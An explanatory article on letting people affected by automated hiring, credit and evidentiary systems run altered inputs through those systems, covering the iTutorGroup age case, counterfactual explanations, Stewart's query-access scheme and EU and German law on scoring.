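# Giving affected people query access to the AI systems that judge them

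## What does it mean to query a system that judges you?

Employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and public agencies use automated systems to sort and score people. Those people usually learn the outcome and, in some fields, a few reasons for it. They can rarely find out what the system would have done with a slightly different application. Proposals made between 2014 and 2026 would let them find out. For example, someone refused a loan could run the same file through the system with one entry changed and compare the two results, without applying again.

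One job applicant came close to querying a system that judged her, without any special access. In early 2020 an American woman over 55 applied online to iTutorGroup, a group of companies that hired tutors in the United States to teach English to students in China. According to the trade publication HR Dive, reporting on the later court complaint, she entered her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. About a day later she resubmitted the same details with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The law firm Jackson Lewis also describes the date as the only change.

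She took the matter to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal law against workplace discrimination, and the agency sued in May 2022. It alleged that the companies had programmed their software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that more than 200 qualified applicants had been rejected as a result. The companies denied the allegations and argued that their tutors were independent contractors, whom the federal age discrimination statute does not protect. The two sides settled in 2023, and the EEOC (2023) announced that iTutorGroup would pay $365,000. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), a court order whose terms both sides accepted, contains no admission of wrongdoing and no findings of fact, so the story of the two applications remains an allegation that no court tested. The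 decree also forbids the companies to ask for a date of birth before making a job offer if they resume hiring tutors in the United States.

The second application was a counterfactual query, a test input that changes one or more facts in a real or invented case to see whether the output changes. Only the birth date had changed, so it is the obvious explanation for the different result. A day had passed, so a new vacancy or a recruiter's intervention could also have made the difference, but the speed of the first rejection suggests a fixed rule.

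It helped that the alleged rule was so crude. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review of the agency's lawsuits, notes that the complaint described only a form that asked for a date of birth and a setting that rejected people past a certain age, although many commentators called this the first case about artificial intelligence in hiring. Changing one field can expose a rule like that, but two tries would seldom be enough against a model that weighs hundreds of facts together.

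Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, says instead that the discrimination came to light through patterns in many applicants' results. Both kinds of evidence may have mattered, since one woman's resubmission could not by itself support a claim on behalf of 200 people. But the resubmission is central to the accounts of the complaint. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* also shows that the parties had postponed exchanging evidence about the other rejected applicants until a second phase of the case, and they settled before that phase began.

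### The basic terms

A decision subject is a person about whom an automated system makes or informs a decision. The term appears in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). It covers people whose cases a human signs off on as well as people whom software alone rejects.

The tutor applicant was a decision subject with black-box access, meaning she could submit inputs and see outputs but not the model's inner workings. She had this access only because anyone could fill in the application form, and using it meant entering a false date of birth in a live application. Most decision subjects could not do even that. A lender that pulls a credit file, or an agency that checks a claim against tax records, supplies many of the inputs itself, and the applicant cannot change them by filling in the form again.

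A test interface would let people query the decision model through a separate channel, without making a real application, so their queries would deceive nobody and leave no trace on a credit file. Its operator would probably set a query budget, the number of queries that a person or group may make; Stewart suggests 50. The operator would also have to decide what each query returns. A yes or no would show only whether a change altered the decision, while a score would also show how far the change moved the result, making each query more useful to the person asking and more revealing of the model.

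### Explanations, queries and audits

People often run together four things that a decision subject might want.

An explanation is the organisation's account of why the system decided as it did. US credit law requires lenders to give one after a refusal. Barocas and colleagues report that these notices in practice list at most four reasons, such as "length of employment". Official guidance allows a lender to leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may cite length of residence without adding that it was too short. The applicant learns which facts mattered, but not whether changing any of them would have changed the decision.

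A counterfactual explanation tells a person how the system's output would have differed under one change, or set of changes, chosen by the system's owner. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* as a way to give people useful information about a complex model without disclosing how the model works. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because her income was £30,000 and that it would have agreed at £45,000. In general, the explanation lists values the person had, gives alternatives to them, and states the score the system would have returned with those alternatives and everything else held constant. Ideally, the alternatives differ as little as possible from the actual values. Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to give these explanations after both favourable and unfavourable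 decisions, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

Several such statements can be true of the same refusal, so somebody has to choose among them. "As little as possible" requires a measure of distance, and arithmetic alone cannot determine how much income equals a year in a job. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data equate an extra year of work with $5,000 of income and a competitor whose data equate it with $10,000. The same applicant could get different advice from each.

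Wachter and colleagues' own trial shows this effect. They used a model that scored law students on their earlier grades, law school admission test results and race. When they switched to another measure of distance, grades dropped out of the explanations. Two of the five students in their example would have learned that they needed a higher test result and had to be white. In that instance the method revealed the model's reliance on race, but it can also hide such reliance. An owner who highlights whatever is easiest to change will leave out traits that nobody can change, as Barocas and colleagues point out, and the applicant may believe that the outcome was within her control. A lender could also pick the counterfactual that leads to the interest rate it most wants to charge.

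Stewart distinguishes counterfactual explanations, where the organisation chooses the variations, from counterfactual queries, where the affected person chooses them and can go straight to the fact she distrusts. But she needs a suspicion to test. The model's owner can search it for the decisive fact, while a person without any lead might, as Wachter and colleagues observe, have to check tens of thousands of items for mistakes. The two methods can be combined. The owner's explanation would give her a first lead, and she would use queries to confirm it and then look at what it left out.

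An audit measures how a system treats a whole population, for instance whether it rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. Audits are carried out by regulators, hired auditors, and outsiders who send in matched or invented applicants. Stewart argues that if an audit finds a 3 per cent disparity between groups, a rejected applicant cannot use that figure to contest her own refusal. Conversely, a single refusal that changes to an acceptance is strong evidence about that case but very weak evidence about how many others went the same way.

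### A worked scorecard

A scorecard is a model that adds up points for each fact about a person and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose a lender's scorecard starts every applicant at 400 points. It adds 120 if the file shows no missed payment, adds 15 for each year at the current address, up to five years, and subtracts 10 for each credit enquiry (each time a lender looked up the applicant's file). The lender approves anyone who reaches 500.

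An applicant has lived at her address for two years, and her file shows three enquiries and a missed payment that she disputes. She scores 400, and the lender refuses her. If she had a test interface, she might try three changes, one at a time.

| Input | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File as recorded | 400 + 0 + 30 − 30 | 400 | Refused |
| Disputed missed payment removed | 400 + 120 + 30 − 30 | 520 | Approved |
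| Five years at the address | 400 + 0 + 75 − 30 | 445 | Refused |
| No credit enquiries | 400 + 0 + 30 − 0 | 430 | Refused |

Only the disputed entry decides the case. A further query, with five years at the address and no enquiries, would return 475. That is the highest score anyone with a missed payment on file can reach, so no other improvement could have got her the loan. Without the entry, she could have had as many as five enquiries and still passed.

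The lender might instead have sent her a notice of reasons listing the missed payment, the short residence and the number of enquiries. All three lowered her score, so she might sensibly conclude that staying at her address for three more years would help. A counterfactual explanation would have served her better, because only one change would have altered the decision and the lender would have had to name it.

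That result depends on the cut-off. If it were lowered to 440, either removing the missed payment or having five years at the address would be enough to get her the loan. The lender could truthfully tell her only about the address, and she would never learn that correcting the missed payment she disputes would also have worked. Stewart identifies this gap in US credit reporting law, which requires lenders to give a refused consumer the main factors in the decision but doesn't require them to let her test whether correcting a disputed debt would change it.

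### What the answers leave open

The score of 520 does not prove that she paid on time. She entered a file without the missed payment, and the scorecard added 120 points, as it would for anyone. Wachter and colleagues note that counterfactual statements in general describe what the decision-maker believes, which "need not reflect reality". Their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. To get the entry corrected, she still needs bank records or a letter from the creditor, but the query gives her a good reason to look for them.

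No number of queries can show that a missed payment should lower a credit score by 120 points. That requires evidence about how borrowers with and without a missed payment later repay, and sometimes a legal judgment. Even if the tutor applicant's two submissions had proved beyond doubt that the age rule existed, the companies could still have argued that the statute did not cover their tutors.

A test interface can reproduce a scorecard's total, but not the judgment of a loan officer who read the file afterward. The officer may have approved other applicants who scored 480, or may have had a separate reason for refusing this one that would have applied at 520 too.

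The answers also should not be read as advice, because a query changes one fact and holds the others fixed, while in life changing one fact can change others. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who takes a better-paid job to raise his income and thereby reduces his length of employment, which the lender also counts. The applicant with two years at her address can type in five, but she will have to wait three years for that to be true, and by then the lender may be using a different scorecard.

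If she assumes that the points simply add up, she can also use the four scores in the table to work out the starting total and the value of every item, though not the five-year cap. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist free exploration for this sort of reason. The objections to query access concern four risks: that testers will copy the model, that applicants will game it by changing what it measures without changing what it is meant to predict, that its answers will leak personal data about other people, and that its owner will rig the test so that the tested system behaves better than the one in use.

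## What has been proposed, and how would it work?

*The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014), a law review article, made an early proposal about credit scores. It proposed giving people harmed by secret scores some of the protections that due process, an American constitutional guarantee, gives them against government. One of these was "interactive modeling", which would help consumers plan by letting them change entries in their credit history on a screen and see how their score would change.

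In one example, a woman learns from her credit report that a bill is thirty days overdue. She could pay it now with a payday loan, at a very high interest rate, or work overtime and pay it in forty days, when it would be seventy days late. The loan may be worth its cost if her score will fall by 100 points once the bill is sixty days late, but she should wait if it will fall by only five. A notice of reasons cannot help her choose, because nobody has refused her anything yet.

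The software that scores her in forty days may differ from today's. A credit score can depend on hundreds of shifting variables, and a default may count for less in a year of mass foreclosures. Citron and Pasquale therefore suggested also running her hypothetical history through old versions of the software, to show how the same choice would have affected her score on, say, three past dates. If the late bill would have lowered her score by about 100 points each time, she could plan around that figure. If the drops ranged from five to 100 points, she would know not to rely on any of them.

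They expected the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to look for discrimination this way, rather than consumers. Its technologists would run scoring systems on sets of hypothetical cases that policy experts had designed. The agency would also see the data, source code and programmers' notes. Later proposals would give part of this task to the person being scored.

Barocas and colleagues give a reason to let people explore a system themselves. To recommend the most useful change to an applicant, a lender would have to know about her health, family and plans to study, and collecting all that to respect her choices would invade her privacy. The applicant already knows these things and can look for the outcome she wants, such as a loan below a certain interest rate. To keep her from giving up after trying a few changes, the lender could offer several different explanations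 as starting points.

But the same paper expects firms to resist such exploration for fear of having their models copied. If they do resist, they will grant extensive access only where the law requires it, and they will press for a limit on the number of queries.

### Planning and contesting

Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the queries a person needs to contest a refusal hardly overlap with those she needs to plan her next application. To plan, she should vary things she can change, such as her savings, whereas to contest the refusal she should vary things that ought not to count, such as race or age, which she usually cannot change.

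Huang and Grote propose that decision subjects test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times, with help from a case worker. Their main example is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose rejections for low-skill service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Behm knew his diagnosis but might not have realised that it was relevant to the test. A case worker who knew both his history and the hiring system could have suggested asking whether a different test result would have changed the decision. Huang and Grote don't say how many queries to allow, but they describe two ways to use a small number: start with the most plausible suspicion, or spread the queries across different kinds of fact.

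They think queries are the wrong tool for catching one common kind of mistake, an error in the recorded data. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it concerned that ratio and she noticed that her true ratio already met the standard. Showing her the file and asking whether it is correct would be quicker and would catch other errors too. A test interface should therefore display the recorded inputs before anyone uses a query.

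### Testing the software behind criminal evidence

Criminal defendants have an older claim to test the systems used against them, because American courts rely on the defence to probe the prosecution's evidence. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) sets out how the defence could do this. Its running example is probabilistic genotyping software, which compares a defendant's DNA with DNA from a crime scene, often a mixture from several people. The software estimates how much more probable the crime-scene DNA is if the defendant contributed to it than if a random, unrelated person did. In a 2016 case, two leading programs led to different conclusions about the same sample.

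Reading the source code can reveal programming mistakes but not how often the program errs. Validation studies measure error rates, but on samples that may look nothing like the one in a particular case. Abebe and colleagues imagine a program that correctly analyses 99 per cent of mixtures and is always wrong on the other 1 per cent. Despite its high average accuracy, it would give a wrong result for any defendant whose sample belongs to that 1 per cent.

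Under this proposal, the defence would choose the test cases. It would start with a database of DNA samples whose true contributors are known, and pick a feature of the defendant's case that could affect the program's accuracy. If the crime-scene sample held 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, the defence might select the known samples with between 95 and 105. It would make further selections by number of contributors, laboratory equipment, or several features together. It would also choose a performance measure, such as how often the program wrongly includes someone as a contributor, and a pass mark.

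Let *A* be the program, *Q* a selection of test cases and *F* the family of selections. The program passes only if check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*, so the selection on which it performs worst decides the result. A selection too small for a confident estimate also counts as a failure.

Running the program on samples with known contributors shows how often its output is wrong, which a counterfactual query cannot measure. Changing an entry in a loan file, for example, shows only whether the output changes. Measuring the error rate requires many cases with known answers, and a refused borrower doesn't have them because nobody can observe whether the people a lender turned away would have repaid.

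The defence could also abuse the freedom to choose by selecting only cases on which the program is known to fail. Courts can exclude irrelevant tests, but Abebe and colleagues do not settle what should happen when the prosecution disputes a selection that is arguably relevant. In practice, defendants face more basic obstacles. In one case, the vendor of TrueAllele, a genotyping program, at first let the defence view the source code only on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. Most defence offices also lack staff who could test such programs. The paper recommends publicly funding technical specialists within those offices, because a neutral oversight body would not search for failures on a defendant's behalf.

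### From refusal to appeal

Stewart offers the most detailed scheme for people who have not gone to court. It would apply when an algorithm played a material part in an adverse decision, even if a human made the final choice. The algorithm's part would be presumed material unless the organisation showed otherwise. The person would have 30 days to request access.

An affected person's queries must run on the version of the model that decided her case. If the organisation has updated the model but kept the original, she tests the original, and any difference between the two may help her show that the original was defective. If the organisation has discarded the original, there is a presumption in her favour, much as a court may assume the worst about evidence that a party failed to preserve. Organisations would also have to keep logs for three years. Citron and Pasquale wanted old versions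 to show how scores drift over time, but this proposal uses a single retained version as evidence.

The affected person gets 50 queries for each decision. Each query returns a score, a confidence interval and a percentile ranking, but nothing about the model's internals, its training data or other people. Stewart reasons that a legitimate challenge rarely concerns more than five to ten factors, each needing two to five variations, or 10 to 50 queries in total. Regulators could adjust the limit. It is also meant to be too low to let anyone copy the model, but whether it is depends heavily on the kind of model.

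Regulators would specify a default set of variations to test in each field, after public comment, and 10 to 15 queries would cover race, gender, age and disability. For the most serious decisions, these tests would run automatically when an affected person asked for access, and she would receive a report in plain language. She could use the remaining 35 to 40 queries to test her own suspicions, such as whether a year out of work had counted against her.

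Any one of four results would give her grounds for appeal:

- A change moves the assessment across the cut-off.
- A change shifts her ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
- She is within 10 percentile points of the cut-off, and a change shifts her ranking by more than five.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination, as when terms associated with age lower the score each time.

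Only the first and last can be used with a system that returns just yes or no. The 15-point threshold is meant to exceed random variation, which Stewart estimates at two to five points from informal tests. The five-point threshold leaves almost no margin above that variation. It also counts movement in either direction, so a change that makes a failing result worse could start an appeal. Stewart's example is an applicant who falls from the 56th percentile to the 48th when the cut-off is the 60th.

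Meeting a threshold obliges the organisation to explain why the variation should matter, but does not reverse the decision. An adjudicator then judges the explanation. An employer could not avoid this duty by saying that a manager had independently reached the same view. If the score influenced the manager, the employer must explain the score's sensitivity, and if it did not, the employer must explain why it uses the score at all. Huang and Grote set a similar standard, under which evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review. Shifting the burden of explanation to the organisation may matter more than the query interface, because otherwise an applicant who found a suspicious result would have to discover its cause inside a system she cannot see.

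Access would vary with the stakes, in three tiers. People would get full access to systems used in criminal justice, healthcare, employment, housing and credit. They would get limited access, or access through a representative, to those used in content moderation, insurance and education. For recommendations and advertising, the public would get only aggregate information.

Stewart proposes mediated access for systems meant to catch people who try to evade them. An intermediary would act for the person affected. For example, if a fraud detector froze someone's bank account, they might use a licensed representative, who could examine the system but would face professional sanctions for misusing what they learned. A regulator could also test the system on behalf of everyone affected, or a neutral third party could hold the results in confidence. Another safeguard is to delay access, for example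 by opening a content moderation decision to testing only after 48 hours.

Stewart expects modest demand, by analogy with American credit reports, where about 200 million consumers file some 8 million disputes a year. Each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle, and from this and similar figures Stewart estimates that test interfaces would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deployment. The comparison is more persuasive about demand than about cost, because checking one disputed record is much less work than keeping an old model running, answering 50 queries and then defending the results.

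### Maria's four queries

Stewart illustrates the scheme with an invented applicant, Maria Gonzalez, who is 58 and applies for a senior engineering job. The screening software gives her a score of 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.60, and the employer rejects her. She makes four changes, one at a time.

| Change to the application | New score | Reaches 0.60? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
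| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 | No |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Yes |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | Yes |

Maria's best evidence is the effect of changing her graduation year. With everything else in the application the same, a later year raised her score by 0.29, enough to cross the cut-off. The employer must now explain why a later year should help. In Stewart's account, an answer such as "trained on historical data, we don't know why" is inadequate, and Maria gets relief.

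Even this query may not isolate the effect of the graduation year. The altered application lists a 2011 graduation and 25 years of enterprise experience, so in 2026 the applicant would have started that work about ten years before graduating. A model might respond to this odd combination as well as to the year. Maria could check by shortening the experience to match, but that would take another query.

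The new name changes both her apparent sex and ethnicity, so the rise to 0.58 does not show which mattered. Two more queries, for Michael Gonzalez and Maria Gordon, would help to separate them. The score also stays below the cut-off, so the result would count only if it formed part of a pattern or if her ranking, which the example does not give, had moved far enough.

The employer's best reply concerns the last two changes. J2EE and SOAP are older technologies for building business software than Spring Boot and REST, and a company may have good reason to prefer people who know the newer ones. "Full-stack" also describes a different kind of work from "enterprise". If Maria lacks the newer skills, she has tested an application from a differently qualified engineer. Her complaint is much stronger if she has those skills and merely described her work in dated language, but an adjudicator cannot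 tell from the scores alone which is true.

### Where the design conflicts with itself

Stewart requires a valid variation to be "semantically equivalent" to the original, meaning that it alters only surface features and preserves whatever is relevant to the legitimate purpose of the assessment. Replacing "J2EE" with "Java enterprise" would qualify. Whether "25 years experience" is equivalent to "extensive experience" depends on whether the exact length matters for the job, which may be what the applicant and the employer disagree about.

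Stewart acknowledges this and leaves the question to the adjudicator, who must first decide whether the variation should be irrelevant and then whether the organisation has justified its system's response. Regulators could settle some disputes in advance. In one hypothetical rule-making, lenders accept that the format of an address should not matter but argue that hourly and annual pay indicate different risks, so the regulator leaves pay to be argued case by case. This division is sensible, but it weakens the promise that the process would take days and require no lawyer, because arguing over which differences are legitimate takes longer than running the queries, and people often hire lawyers to do it.

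The equivalence rule is also poorly suited to one of the main uses of a test interface. The borrower with a disputed missed payment wanted to know whether removing it would get her the loan. Files with and without a missed payment are not equivalent, and the lender is entitled to treat them differently. Yet Stewart criticizes US credit reporting law for giving consumers no way to run this test.

The scheme needs separate rules for two kinds of query. If a person's query changes a trait that should not count, and the score changes a lot, the organisation should have to justify the difference. If her query instead corrects information that may be wrong, the organisation should have to decide again only if she then proves the error.

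The scheme's query limits also conflict. To stop people from probing a system through repeated applications, Stewart adds a limit of 10 queries a month across all of a person's applications. Someone with 30 days to use her rights could make only about a fifth of the 50 queries the scheme grants her. The default suite alone takes 10 to 15, so it could use up or exceed the month's allowance before she asked a question of her own. A job seeker rejected by three employers would have to divide the 10 queries among them.

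The rules could work together if the 30 days applied only to requesting access, although 50 queries would then take five months. Exempting the default suite from the monthly limit would help, as would applying the limit separately to each model. Separate limits would also avoid a new privacy problem, because a limit across all applications requires somebody to record every person's queries to every employer, lender and landlord.

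Even the full budget of 50 queries can be too small if traits matter in combination. Huang and Grote describe a system that would reject an applicant if she were white or if she were a man, but would interview her if she were a white man. Testing race and gender separately would miss this. With four traits and one alternative value for each, there are 15 possible combinations of changes, as many as the default suite. With six traits there are 63, which exceeds the budget.

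Stewart lists education and content moderation among the fields where direct access is appropriate, but also places them in the second tier, where access may be limited or go through a representative. A student rejected by an admissions system could not tell from the scheme whether she was entitled to query it herself.

### What 168 legal cases can support

Stewart defends the scheme with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Stewart counted a case as a success if it ended in a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding against the defendant or a settlement of at least $50,000. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. The one success without access was a challenge to California's unemployment fraud controls,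 which the state reversed under public and political pressure.

Explanations seemed to make little difference. Among claimants with access to evidence, 94 per cent succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access failed, though that is too few to settle much.

The totals vary within the paper, and the published list of cases yields yet another set.

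| Source of the count | Successes with access | Successes without access |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 101 of 109 | 1 of 11 |
| Analysis of explanation quality | 101 of 108 | 1 of 13 |
| Robustness checks | 100 of 107 | 1 of 11 |
| Line-by-line count of the case list | 94 of 101 | 1 of 14 |

Stewart's text and the case list also classify some cases differently. The text says that the claimants in a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates had access and lost because the evidence had an innocent explanation, but the case list records that they had no access. The same discrepancy appears in a housing case against Redfin and a case against Macy's. These discrepancies make the exact percentages unreliable, but they do not close the gap between the two groups.

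Stewart says the gap has several possible causes. Lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, and claimants who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop out before a result. Defendants who face damaging disclosures tend to settle. A judge may also order disclosure because a case is strong, and the case may then win for the same reason. Many cases had not finished, including 17 of the 28 without access.

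The coding may widen the gap further. One researcher classified every case, then rechecked 50 of them after two weeks and made the same judgment about access in 47. This shows that the researcher was consistent, but not that a second person would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable allegation, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could only call it biased. Claimants with specific allegations are more likely to win with or without access, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case.

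The list also includes cases that don't involve people contesting a score, such as a Federal Trade Commission case over hidden fees at Grubhub, a food delivery company, and Amazon's own audit of a hiring tool that it then abandoned. Six cases against online platforms count as having full access, and all six failed. Stewart attributes this to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, which left the claimants without a remedy whatever evidence they had.

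The survey supports the limited conclusion that, among people who brought formal challenges and reached a result, those without evidence about the system rarely won. It cannot show that a test interface would have supplied that evidence. It counts court-ordered disclosure, individual scores, aggregate statistics and regulators' findings all as "access", and no category records whether anyone submitted altered inputs. The iTutorGroup case, for example, involved a resubmitted application but is listed only under full access.

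## Does the law already give people such access?

Neither European Union law nor US federal law gives people the right to run altered inputs through the model that judged them and see the results. Both give weaker rights, such as getting reasons and correcting errors. The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* comes closest to query access. Under it, a company may be able to explain a credit score by telling the person how different data would have changed the result.

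### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

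Article 15 lets people obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask whether the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 and, if it does, get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

The word "solely" could have left both articles with little effect, because a credit agency might say that it only calculates a score, while the lender who buys the score might say that a member of staff makes the decision. The Court of Justice closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the ruling means that an agency's automated calculation of a probability can itself be an automated decision if it is decisive for what someone else does, such as granting a loan. People can therefore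 send their Article 15 request to the company that runs the scoring model, which is also the company that would have to run any test. A score that a loan officer merely weighs along with other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The *Dun & Bradstreet* case (C-203/22) began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, which rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the company gave her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that the company had met its obligation, although it had sent her nothing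 more.

The score CK received suggested her credit standing was very good. Either it came from a different calculation than the one the operator used, or the company's account was wrong, and she had no way to find out which.

A Vienna court took up the enforcement dispute and appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had used to build each factor
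- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

With a simple model, CK could have worked out her own counterfactuals from the formula and the intervals. The borrower with the disputed missed payment could have filled in her whole table by hand if she had known the scorecard's starting total, points and five-year cap. A formula with hundreds of interacting inputs would be much less useful to her without software to run it.

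The Court of Justice instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and why it produced its result. Even if the model is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Sending her an algorithm, another complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty, because none of these is concise and intelligible.

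This spares people an explanation they could not understand, but it also weakens any claim to the materials they could use to calculate alternatives themselves. The Court endorsed official guidelines that do not necessarily require companies to disclose the full algorithm, though it did not forbid them to disclose a formula.

### Hearing about a variation and choosing one

The Court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK instead how far "a variation in the personal data" it used would have changed her score. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. For example, a lender might tell the borrower that she would have scored 520 instead of 400 without the missed payment.

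The suggestion supports telling people about variations, but it does not let them choose and run their own. The Court left the Vienna court free to accept this kind of information, among others, but did not require every company to supply it. The Court also did not settle who picks the variation or how many the person gets, so in practice the company decides both. A lender could truthfully name only the borrower's address and never mention the payment she disputes, as in the scorecard example with the lower cut-off.

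A decision subject could argue for more from the law's purpose. According to the Court, people have a right to this information mainly so that they can contest a decision effectively. Someone who suspects that her age counted against her can hardly do that if the company tells her only about her income. She could name the variation she wants in her Article 15 request, and a national court might order the company to answer. But the judgment does not entitle her to that answer, which would still be the company's own report about its model.

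The Vienna court had seen this difficulty and asked whether a person must be able to check the explanation against what really happened. It warned that the right would otherwise be "meaningless and useless" because companies could give false information. The Court of Justice addressed only part of this concern. CK can check her input data under the general right of access, and the company must explain why its two results differed, but the ruling gives her no way to check that explanation. With a test interface, she could have entered her own data and seen whether the model rated her well or badly, though she would also have needed assurance that it was the same model the company had used to judge her.

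The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law and does not decide the dispute itself, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out. The Vienna court must apply the ruling to CK's case, and the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar question. The rules may also change, because the EU is still negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR. The consultancy usd expects agreement in the first half of 2027, according to its *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

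### Who weighs a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything further. Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. The competing interests have to be balanced in each case, and a member state cannot decide the result in advance.

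A company that claims secrecy must therefore hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the person may see and can order full or partial disclosure. The authority or court should prefer a method of disclosure that does not infringe anyone else's rights, but it should not let the company withhold all information. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted CK to have.

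So a judge could read the formula in private, compare it with the company's explanation and give CK only the explanation. She would gain an independent check, but she would have to rely on the judge to think of the tests she might have wanted to run.

The balancing could also help someone who asks for query access. A judge looking for a less intrusive alternative to disclosing a formula might decide that a few answers from the model would reveal less. That argument is weakest for a simple scorecard, because a handful of scores can reveal most of its formula.

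### Germany's new scoring rule

Germany responded to the SCHUFA ruling by adding section 37a to its Federal Data Protection Act. The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), published it on 18 May, and it took effect on 20 November 2026. The section first permits organisations to use scores that predict a person's behaviour when they decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with her, and permits credit agencies to score her ability and willingness to pay. These permissions apply even where Article 22 would otherwise give her a right to object to a purely automated decision.

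In return, the section bars organisations from basing a score on age, sex, name, address, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health information. They must be able to show, by a recognised statistical method, that the data they do use matter to the prediction. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, welcomed the aim of legal certainty but argued that the draft would not achieve it. It also objected to the absolute ban on address data, which is in the final text.

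The section also restricts which unpaid debts a credit agency may count. For example, an agency may count a debt after two written reminders, the first at least four weeks old, if the creditor warned the debtor that an agency might do so and she has not disputed the debt. A borrower who disputes a missed payment can therefore stop an agency from counting it on this ground, but the agency could still count it on another, for instance if a court has confirmed the debt.

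Anyone whom an organisation has scored can ask for the following, normally within a month:

- the personal data and criteria it used
- the relative weights of the criteria that influenced the score most
- how much the score can tell a reader about her
- the scores it has produced and who received them

The borrower may also contest a decision based on the score, give her point of view and have a human decide. The weights would give her more information than a list of reasons, since they would show that a missed payment counts for far more than a short residence. She might not be able to work out from them what score a corrected file would get, and she would also need the lender's cut-off to know whether she would have passed.

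Organisations must keep the information needed for these answers for one year. The section does not require them to keep an old model running, as Stewart's scheme would. This difference matters when an agency changes its method. The Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) contains parliamentary questions and the government's answers. In it, opposition members cited reports that SCHUFA's new scoring system could change people's ratings without any visible change in how they paid their bills. The government replied that section 37a strengthens consumers' rights through rules on permitted data and transparency. It said it had no findings on how many entries held by credit agencies are wrong.

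Lenders have new duties under the same legislation. A lender that refuses a consumer loan because of an agency's report must promptly tell the applicant so, along with what the report contained and the categories of data considered. If any part of a credit check for an ordinary consumer loan uses automated processing, the applicant can demand a clear explanation and a review by a person, but she cannot have the check repeated with different data.

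### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. According to *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025), the deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that have significant effects and rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It does not cover safety systems for critical infrastructure. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers by Agent Liability EU, the right also covers decisions in which a human took part, so it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. The explanation it requires is less specific than the variation in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, and Article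 86 does not let people test the system.

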